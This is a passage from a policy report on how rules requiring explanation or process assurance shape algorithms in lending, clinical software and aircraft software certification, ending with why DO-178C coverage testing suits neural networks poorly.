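The duty has survived. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, effective 21 July, but the main changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, such as discrimination without intent. A lender that cannot identify its principal reasons therefore still breaks the rule, although the CFPB's statement that complexity is no excuse no longer stands.

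A trade column, Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), describes a new "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, that restates the position in Circular 2022-03. The two are so similar in number and content that Liput has probably confused them.

Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct errors. The applicant whose card use was recorded wrongly could then spot the mistake even if the notice never mentioned card use, but he still would not know which of several hundred facts mattered.

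### Has the duty changed how lenders build models?

The requirement to give reasons has not confined lenders to scorecards. Blattner and Spiess chose models, including boosted trees and neural networks, that broadly matched those lenders were using. With Nair and colleagues' method, a lender can comply without simplifying its model by calculating the reasons afterwards. The method first requires grouping related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand. For example, several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". Broad groups make the notice easier to read but less specific.

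A milder change is to add monotonicity constraints, which force a model's score to move in only one direction as a given factor changes. They can ensure, for example, that an extra late payment never improves an applicant's score. One company in Blattner and Spiess's study supplied boosted trees with these constraints. They suit a law that lets lenders name a factor without saying how it counted, because the applicant will guess the direction correctly. An assessor can also verify the constraints on the model itself. But the constraints do not make the reasons exact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the model is monotonic because every added problem either raises the risk score or leaves it unchanged, yet the three methods still disagree about which problems are responsible for the score.

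Scoring companies use the duty to give reasons as a selling point. Zest AI (2025), which sells machine-learning models to lenders, accuses established competitors of trying to steer the industry toward "so-called 'interpretable' models". It argues that its own method gives accurate reasons for complex models' decisions, and that inferior methods can produce inaccurate notices. Zest AI has a commercial interest in these claims, and its competitors have one in disputing them. Still, the dispute suggests that the law has created demand for accurate reasons that the market did not create on its own. A lender that must send accurate reasons has a motive to pay for them, even though most of the benefit goes to the applicant.

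Whether lenders have given up accuracy is harder to establish. In a law-journal note, Knight (2024) argues that existing law may compel lenders to forgo new scoring technology, with little benefit to consumers, and calls for lighter regulation of the notices. The claim about lenders is a prediction about incentives. To test it, researchers would need to know which models lenders rejected because of the notices and how much better those models predicted default.

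They would also have to rule out other explanations for any preference for simple models. Blattner and Spiess identify three areas of regulation that push lenders toward transparency. Besides the notices, lenders have had to investigate whether their models disadvantage protected groups, and banks must manage the risk that a model fails, for example when the economy changes. Lael Brainard, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned banks about opaque lending models and called the existing guidelines on model risk "a good place to start", according to *Fed's Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit*. Habit is another explanation, since lenders were using scorecards before Congress passed ECOA in 1974.

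Two comparisons could help separate these causes. Online lenders that are not banks owe applicants the same notices, but bank supervisors do not check how they manage model risk. If these lenders use much more complex models than banks do for similar loans, the notices are probably not the main constraint. Researchers could also compare a bank's loan approval model with the model it uses to decide who receives advertisements, which does not normally produce refusals that need reasons. If the bank's risk rules treat both models alike and only the lending model is simple, the notices are a more likely cause, although the higher stakes of lending could also explain the difference.

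The 2026 amendment to Regulation B provides a third opportunity to learn why lenders buy explanation tools. It removed the "effects test", under which a practice that disadvantaged a protected group could break the rule even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The duty to give reasons stayed the same. If lenders now stop buying explanation tools, discrimination testing was probably behind much of the demand. If they keep buying them, that would suggest they use the tools to prepare the notices or to comply with model-risk rules.

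### The European approach in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU has interpreted a similar duty as requiring more. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her finances by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She used her GDPR right to meaningful information to ask how the assessment was made.

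According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave a woman, CK, a credit score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It withheld the rest as a trade secret. The answer may have been true, but it could not help her see why she had failed the credit check. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then concluded that the company had already told CK enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK went back to court.

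The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. His list included the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rest was accurate. With those items, an outsider could recalculate her score and compare it with other people's.

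The CJEU viewed explanations differently. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* notes that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough either. A patient applicant might learn a good deal from a scorecard's formula, but she would learn nothing from the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

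The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell the applicant who missed approval by 3.5 that lower card use would have got him the loan. Regulation B allows the lender to leave card use out of the notice, and a lender that does mention it does not have to say how it affected the decision.

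Statements of this kind are also easier to verify than a ranking of reasons. An inspector can change the one figure, run the model again and see whether it approves the applicant, without deciding how much each factor contributed. A company can produce such a statement without an interpretable model, so the ruling does not force developers to abandon opaque ones. The ruling also leaves some room for evasion, because several different changes might each have led to approval, and the company could choose to mention the least embarrassing or least useful one.

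A company can no longer automatically refuse to give an explanation because it believes this would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The procedure also helps with verification, because an official who has the formula can compare it with the company's proposed explanation. Regulation B's rules on notices give applicants no comparable procedure.

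In other respects the American duty is broader. It covers refusals by people as well as by machines, while the European right mainly concerns automated decisions, including scores that a lender relies on heavily, as the SCHUFA ruling established. American lenders must also contact every refused applicant, who has a right to the reasons without having to argue about the formula. CK had to ask for an explanation and then sue. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour, and sent the case back to the Vienna court to decide what the company had to tell her.

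## US rules that reward or require transparency in clinical software

American lenders must explain a refusal, but for some medical software Congress chose to reward transparency instead. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can check the basis of its advice for themselves. In 2024 a federal health agency ordered vendors of medical-record software to give users a list of facts about their predictive tools. That order lapses on 28 December 2026, just under two years after it took effect, while the Cures Act exemption is still in place.

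### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and the makers of many devices need its clearance or approval before they can sell them. The Cures Act took some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients, out of the legal definition of a device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program must meet all four of these criteria:

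1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

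Suppose a program reads a patient's chart, including blood-pressure readings from routine appointments, and recommends a drug to the doctor. If it also analysed the trace from a heart monitor, it would fail the first criterion and remain a device, however clear its explanations were. If it advised the patient directly, it would fail the third. If it does neither, its exemption will probably depend on the fourth criterion.

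This gives developers a financial reason to make their software reviewable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects the device route to cost $400,000 and take nine months, while a screen showing the guideline and patient data behind each recommendation would cost $100,000. The developer gains by building the screen even if no hospital would pay extra for it. The vendor of an interpretable loan model gets no comparable reward.

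However, the incentive is all or nothing, so a developer whose program already meets the criterion gains nothing more from it by making the basis clearer. The incentive also depends on enforcement, because a company that expects the FDA not to act against it has little reason to qualify.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for, so an inspector would look mainly at the labelling and the screen. The program does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the basis for it. Automation bias could therefore defeat the purpose of the exemption even if the developer meets every condition.

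### How the FDA's reading changed in 2026

The Act does not say what counts as a sufficient basis. The FDA has explained its view in guidance, which does not bind developers or the agency. The agency issued a final version in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026.

The 2022 version was strict about the form of the advice. An FDA graphic from the time shows that software could be exempt if it gave doctors a list of options, but not if it produced a risk score, the probability of a disease, or an output that required urgent action. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee.

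The table compares the two versions.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Device, because doctors must get a list of options | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk scores and predictions | Device | FDA will not enforce device rules against certain prediction software |
| Time-critical advice | Device | Generally still a device |
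| Reviewable basis | Plain-language account of purpose, inputs and algorithm, plus relevant patient data and unknowns | Much the same, with the account covering how the developer built and validated the algorithm |

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* is the source for the first two changes, and a summary by the CITI Program, a training provider, is the source for the third row's 2026 entry. Excluding time-critical software makes sense because a doctor with seconds to act has no time for review.

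Lawyers disagree about how much the updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes them as "more than minor". The requirements for a reviewable basis barely changed. Most of the loosening concerns the third criterion, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also found.

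That loosening may have given more developers a reason to make their software reviewable. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave only one recommendation was a device even if doctors could check every step, so making it reviewable didn't help its developer avoid device rules. Under the 2026 guidance, the same program can avoid those rules, but only if it meets the other criteria, including the fourth, which requires reviewability. This incentive depends on developers still expecting the FDA to act against software that doesn't meet the criteria.

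### Can an opaque model qualify?

Neither version rules out opaque models. The 2026 guidance, as the National Law Review summarises it, recommends that developers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, in enough detail for the doctor "to understand the basis of the recommendation". The developer of a neural network can readily describe its training data and test results, but would find it harder to explain why the network recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

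Like Article 13 of the AI Act, the rule can be read strictly or leniently. On the lenient reading, the doctor needs to be able to check only the recommendation, not the model. If the blood-pressure program shows her the patient's readings, his other medicines and the relevant guideline, she can judge whether the drug is suitable without knowing how the network arrived at it. This works less well for a program that predicts a complication from hundreds of entries in the chart, because no guideline covers that combination of facts and the model is the only basis for the prediction.

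Some people who design such tools support the strict reading. *Integrating quantitative biometrics and automated risk stratification for ophthalmic surgical triage*, a 2026 paper on planning eye surgery, notes that the exemption depends on whether the clinician can review the basis of each recommendation, and concludes that developers should favour explainable models whose logic others can audit. It contrasts such models with the Epic Health Composite Score, a proprietary score whose variables and weights are not public.

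### Signs that developers respond

A developer can respond to the exemption in three main ways: make its product reviewable, narrow the product until it qualifies, or accept device regulation. No one seems to have counted how many developers have done each, and most of the available evidence is advice to developers.

The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers who want to stay exempt to invest above all in labelling and in screens that support independent judgement. After the 2022 guidance, the lawyer Kyle Faget told Medtech Insight's *Expert* that companies should re-evaluate how they had classified their software. Lawyers presumably give this advice because clients want it, but the advice doesn't show that any product changed. Better labelling is much cheaper than a more interpretable model, so developers who follow Katten's advice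 may change only the labels and the screen.

Narrowing a product to keep it exempt can make it worse. The FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a "pattern", so software that uses them fails the first criterion for exemption, while software that uses occasional readings of vital signs generally passes. The developer of the blood-pressure program could therefore drop a feed from a wearable monitor, even if the extra data would have improved the recommendations.

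Researchers could measure the exemption's effect by comparing programs that work from charts, which can qualify for it, with similar programs that read scans, which cannot. Scan-reading programs are devices whatever their developers do, so the exemption gives those developers no reason to make the programs' advice reviewable. If chart-based programs became easier to review after 2016 and scan-reading programs did not, the exemption would be a likely cause. Other explanations would remain possible, though, because reading a scan differs from reading a chart.

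### Thirty-one facts about every predictive tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

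In January 2024, ONC issued a rule known as HTI-1 that added requirements for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, inside certified records. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers did not have to offer such tools but had to document any they did offer.

From January 2025 they had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts covered:

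- who developed the tool and who funded it
- its intended uses and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data behind it, including any use of patients' demographic data
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The information had to be in plain language, but the software could link to it instead of showing it on the doctor's main screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the rule as allowing "direct display, drill down, or link out".

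Besides this disclosure, HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. Neither requirement meant that the models had to be interpretable.

### Whether anyone read them

No independent study appears to have measured how fully developers filled in the attributes or how often users opened them. When ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, it wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.

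This is weak evidence that nobody read the attributes. Developers and hospitals would hold any records of who opened them, and they have little reason to publish those records. The requirement was also less than a year old. And patients may benefit even if no doctor reads the attributes, because a hospital's purchasing committee could read them once and reject a bad sepsis model.

There are some signs of that kind of use. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body, wrote a template called the "applied model card" to help developers comply. The appendix *ONC HTI-1*, in an online handbook on governing medical AI, includes the attributes in a checklist for new tools and states that the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards for their own AI. But surveys cited in the review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*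 suggest that many hospitals do little checking. In one, 47.4% had not assessed the accuracy of their AI tools. In another, only 44% had tested for bias locally, although they used models from their record vendor. Hospitals that never test a model are less likely to read the vendor's figures, though they might need them more than others do.

### The repeal

Another reason ONC gave for its proposal was that it had found no evidence of the benefits it predicted when it adopted HTI-1. It had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. ONC also cited an executive order on removing barriers to AI, and developers' complaints that the requirement was burdensome and held back innovation.

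The record vendors' strongest complaint was that HTI-1 applied to them but not to the many other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC conceded that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. This gap also let developers avoid the requirement by selling their predictive tools outside a certified record.

The California Attorney General's Office (2026) opposed removing the attributes and compared them to a nutrition label. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removal, and some commenters pointed out that the attributes' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety.

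ONC finalised the repeal anyway in October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5 that removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. It compromised on other parts of the proposal, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removes only 14 and keeps the basic requirements on privacy and security. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule, not from removing the source attributes alone. ONC also argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lower barriers will bring in more developers and give hospitals more choice, but more choice will help hospitals less if they cannot tell good tools from bad ones.

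ONC also justified the repeal by arguing that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. This argument is unconvincing for many tools, because the Cures Act exempts them from the FDA's device rules. Nonalgorithmic points out that only the nondiscrimination rule remains for these tools. Nine months before ONC finalised the repeal, the FDA had also widened the range of software it would not regulate.

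Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group might succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. If most hospitals do not ask, either they never valued the information or they cannot get it on their own, and only the first explanation would support ONC's decision.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. A label could have revealed that the vendors earned part of their pay from savings on denials, but only a record of the decisions could show how often reviewers disagreed with the AI.

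### The reward and the order compared

| | Cures Act exemption | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it could change in the product | The screen, the data it uses, the form of its advice, perhaps the model | An information page, and indirectly which tools hospitals buy |
| Who checks | The developer classifies its own software, and the FDA can disagree later | Certification bodies |
| What they can check | Labelling and screens | Whether the attributes are available, and the risk-management records |
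| How a developer could avoid it | Narrow the claims, or rely on a lenient reading of "basis" | Sell the tool outside a certified record |
| Who can reverse it | Congress, though the FDA can change its guidance or decline to enforce | ONC, after public comment |

Compliance with HTI-1 was easier to check because a certifier could go through a list of 31 items. The exemption could affect more of the product, but nobody has to confirm before the software goes on sale that a doctor can review its advice. A trial with planted errors, like the one for loan officers, could test this, but the National Law Review's list of the FDA's recommendations for making the basis of the advice reviewable does not include one.

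The FDA's guidance is the easiest part to change. The agency issued the January 2026 version without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual, and replaced it 23 days later. But the FDA cannot delete the fourth criterion, because Congress wrote it into the statute. HTI-1 had no such statutory protection, and ONC finalized the repeal ten months after proposing it, even though most commenters were opposed.

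The companies' interests also differed. Developers who qualify for the exemption want to keep it, while record vendors bore the cost of HTI-1 and had asked ONC to change it. When the repeal became final, the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though it did not mention the source attributes. A reward may last longer than an order because the regulated companies defend it. These two cases cannot establish this, because Congress had also put the reward, but not the order, into a statute.

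## Aircraft software certification

An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the aircraft, including its software, whereas much clinical software needs no such approval. The aviation regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Most of their requirements for software developers are process requirements, yet airliners are extremely safe. Aviation is therefore a good place to look for evidence that process requirements can produce safe products.

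### From hazards to software levels

Approval starts before anyone examines code. The manufacturer asks what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as fuel management, stopped working, worked wrongly, or acted when it should not. The last two are often worse. The rules then grade each failure by its effect (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The worst grade, catastrophic, means the aircraft could not continue to fly and land safely. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may be able to cause one.

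Official guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Rushby gives one way to derive that figure. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 such failures to guard against. To expect no crash from any of them in 10 million hours, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

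Nobody can confirm such a rate by running the software and waiting, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore rely on other evidence. In 1992 the American standards organisation RTCA published DO-178B, guidelines for developing and checking airborne software, and in 2012 it issued the current version, DO-178C. Each piece of software gets a level from A to E based on the analysis of the aircraft, and the level determines how many of the guidelines' objectives the developer must meet. The DO-178C counts in the table come from *DO-178C Guidance*, published by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

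| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates come from the guidance on aircraft systems, and none of the software objectives includes one. The objectives require the developer to write plans, describe what the software must do, review those requirements, test the code against them, and control every change. They also require traceability, meaning that an auditor can follow a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. At each level, people outside the development team must do some of this work.

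Graydon and Holloway observe in the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that no objective in DO-178C directly measures the software's effect on safety, or even its correctness. Each objective concerns something an assessor can confirm, such as whether a review took place or how much of the code the tests exercised.

The guidelines are formally optional, like Europe's harmonised standards for AI. The FAA accepts them as one means of getting software approved, "but not the only means". EASA also accepts them in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A developer that chooses to follow them should meet every objective for its software's level.

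### A testing rule that changes the code

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), an objective that applies only at Level A, shows how a rule about testing can affect the software itself. A condition is a statement that is either true or false, and a decision combines conditions to determine what the program does next. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the tests must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

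Take thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the software may open a reverser only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground. In logical form, the decision is A and (B or C). Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Open the reverser? |
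|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever and have different outcomes, so changing the lever alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the right wheels.

Level B software must meet a weaker rule, which requires tests that make each decision come out true at least once and false at least once. Two tests could satisfy it, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the reverser opens only when both sets of wheels are down. The faulty code would pass both tests but fail test 1, because it keeps the reverser shut when it is required to open.

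Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but each added condition doubles the number of combinations. Three conditions have eight combinations, while 36 have about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so 37 tests might be enough for 36 conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite data from five Level A systems in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more.

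The rule affects the product because engineers must derive the tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code. Suppose the requirement says only that the reverser may open "after landing", and the programmer decided what counts as landing. A tester working from that sentence has no reason to try the right wheels alone, so coverage falls short and the team has to find out why. It may have forgotten a test or need to write a more detailed requirement. If no requirement calls for the code, the team should remove it.

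Rushby identifies three purposes for this objective. It makes testing thorough, forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no test can reach. Such code is a hazard because it may run in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried the rule on about 6,000 lines of software that controlled which way a scientific satellite pointed. They first tested the software against its specification, then added the tests needed for MC/DC. The extra work took about 40% of total testing time.

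Coverage analysis revealed several errors that ordinary testing had missed. The software had recorded whether the satellite's solar panels were open as a single 0 or 1, and the developers later gave each of the four panels its own digit. Some code still checked for a value of 1, but the value was no longer 1 when all the panels were open. The satellite would have used the wrong figures for its balance, but the difference was too small to notice in simulations. Coverage analysis revealed the error because the tests could never make that condition true. It also exposed behaviour missing from the specification, and unneeded code that the developers removed.

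This is clearer evidence for coverage testing than for choosing MC/DC over a weaker rule. Dupuy and Leveson report that the weaker rule would also have exposed the panel error, although partly by luck. One problem was found only because of MC/DC, and it would have done no damage.

They also describe how programmers can make MC/DC easier to satisfy by breaking a complicated decision into a chain of simple ones. MC/DC requires more than the weaker rule only when a decision combines several conditions, as just 11% of the satellite's decisions did. The chains are easier to test but harder to read and prone to errors, so a developer who wrote code mainly to pass the coverage check could make the code worse.

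### Why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures

Level A software must be a hundred times less likely to fail than Level B software, but DO-178C sets only two more objectives for Level A than for Level B. All the objectives concern whether the software meets its requirements. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower rate of failure.

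His answer builds on work by Littlewood and by Bertolini and Strigini. He calls software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it operates. Software can be correct, meaning that it meets its requirements, without being perfect. For example, a fuel system may pump fuel between the tanks exactly as its requirements state, but it isn't perfect unless those requirements also keep the engines supplied and the aircraft balanced.

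No assessor can be certain that software is perfect, but she can judge how likely it is. The chance of failure then splits into two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure given perfection) × P(perfection) + P(failure given imperfection) × P(imperfection)

Perfect software does not fail, so the first part is zero. With cautious estimates of the other two quantities, this leaves a bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfection) × P(failure given imperfection)

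More reviews and tests make it less likely that a flaw remains. That lowers P(imperfection), and the bound on failure falls with it.

Industries use the two factors differently. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, so they set P(imperfection) to 1 and require enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted evidence that the chance of imperfection was below one in ten, testing to one failure in 100 demands would give the same assurance for much less money. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so all the assurance has to come from the development process. To reach 10⁻⁹, DO-178B would have to leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance of any flaw.

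Rushby doubts that it does. By 2011 software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several other incidents. These systems had flown far less than a billion hours, so he put the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they don't claim this testing as evidence under DO-178B. If it shows that imperfect software has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that the software is imperfect need only be about 1 in 10,000 to match that rate, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

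These are rough judgements, and Rushby acknowledges that he skips steps, such as distinguishing failures per hour from failures per demand. The 10⁻⁷ figure is based on incidents that did not bring an aircraft down, while 10⁻⁹ is a target for failures that would, so the gap between them does not mean that aircraft crash a hundred times too often.

### The record and the Boeing 737 MAX

When Rushby wrote, no one had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. About half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, and a warning system that depends on software had largely ended such accidents.

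Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports 189 deaths near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and 157 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when its angle to the oncoming air is too steep.

MCAS seems to have done what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe. In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), an email discussion among safety engineers, Daniels wrote that there was no evidence that the software had failed to meet its requirements. In his view, its engineers seem to have considered only a single activation, and not that MCAS might activate repeatedly until it had pushed the nose fully down. The FAA's summary of the aircraft's return to service (2021) lists this repetition as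 a safety issue, along with the system's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

In Rushby's terms, the software may have been correct but was not perfect. An auditor who compared the code with its requirements might have found nothing wrong. The ban on catastrophic single faults would have helped only if the hazard assessors had recognised that a faulty sensor could lead to a catastrophe.

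A participant in the same email discussion cites a report by the US Congress that Boeing changed the conditions under which MCAS activated without revisiting the hazard assessment. The FAA also commissioned a review of the certification by experts from NASA, the FAA itself and nine other aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recounts that Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then modified it for low speeds, and that the system went from relatively benign to much more aggressive. According to Reuters, the review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted to the FAA.

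The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of a design it first approved in 1967, so the rules for modified aircraft required Boeing to reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. But the procedure did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how pilots respond. The review warned that compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

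The FAA has long delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that insiders may know a system better than outsiders and that delegation puts more people on the task. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the review of the 737 MAX found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who did this work. The review also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

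AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the review's conclusion that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved. The review raised poor communication between Boeing and the FAA only as a possible explanation for why nobody caught the danger in the revised MCAS.

The crashes also bear on human oversight. Nine days after the first one, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the aircraft's tail surface moved by itself. The second aircraft crashed four months later. The review questioned whether pilots who are startled and hear several alarms at once recognise and react to a failure as quickly as the FAA assumed. It recommended that manufacturers remove hazards through design and rely less on pilots to deal with them. Pilots are far better trained than most people who will oversee AI systems, and they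 practise emergencies in simulators.

### What explains the good record?

Even after the two crashes, flying was very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But it is hard to say how much of this safety is due to DO-178B and DO-178C.

Rushby lists several other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and publish what went wrong, and later rules take account of it. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so old lessons still apply. Few companies make their systems, and most of those companies have long experience and take safety seriously. Graydon and Holloway report that some participants at a workshop they organised thought the best teams would keep building safe software if the standards disappeared. If so, the standards might still keep out incompetent companies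 or give inspectors grounds to demand a better design.

The kinds of failure that occur are more informative than the overall record. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B checks code against requirements in great detail but leaves most of the question of whether the requirements are safe to a separate process. Holloway and Graydon (2018) also point out this dependence in *Explicate '78*, a study for the FAA. The failures, including MCAS, occurred where the guidelines check least, as one would expect if the checking works. A careful company culture alone should reduce both kinds of error, though requirements may simply be harder to get right than code.

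Outsourcing could provide a better test of the guidelines. Rushby observed that manufacturers were outsourcing more software work to companies with no tradition of safety culture and supervising their suppliers less closely. If software from those companies fails no more often than software from established companies certified to the same level, the guidelines probably account for much of the software's reliability. Researchers would need the companies' unpublished defect records to make this comparison.

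### Why machine learning does not fit

DO-178C assumes that people write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. To build a neural network that finds runways in camera images, developers instead collect images, label the runways, and let a training program adjust perhaps millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels. An auditor cannot trace the value of a particular weight to a requirement, as they can with a line of ordinary code.

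Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) has almost no value for testing neural networks. The code that runs a typical network repeats one small calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This calculation has a single decision with a single condition, so a few test images would probably achieve full coverage. The same code with random weights would also achieve full coverage, even though it could not detect a runway.

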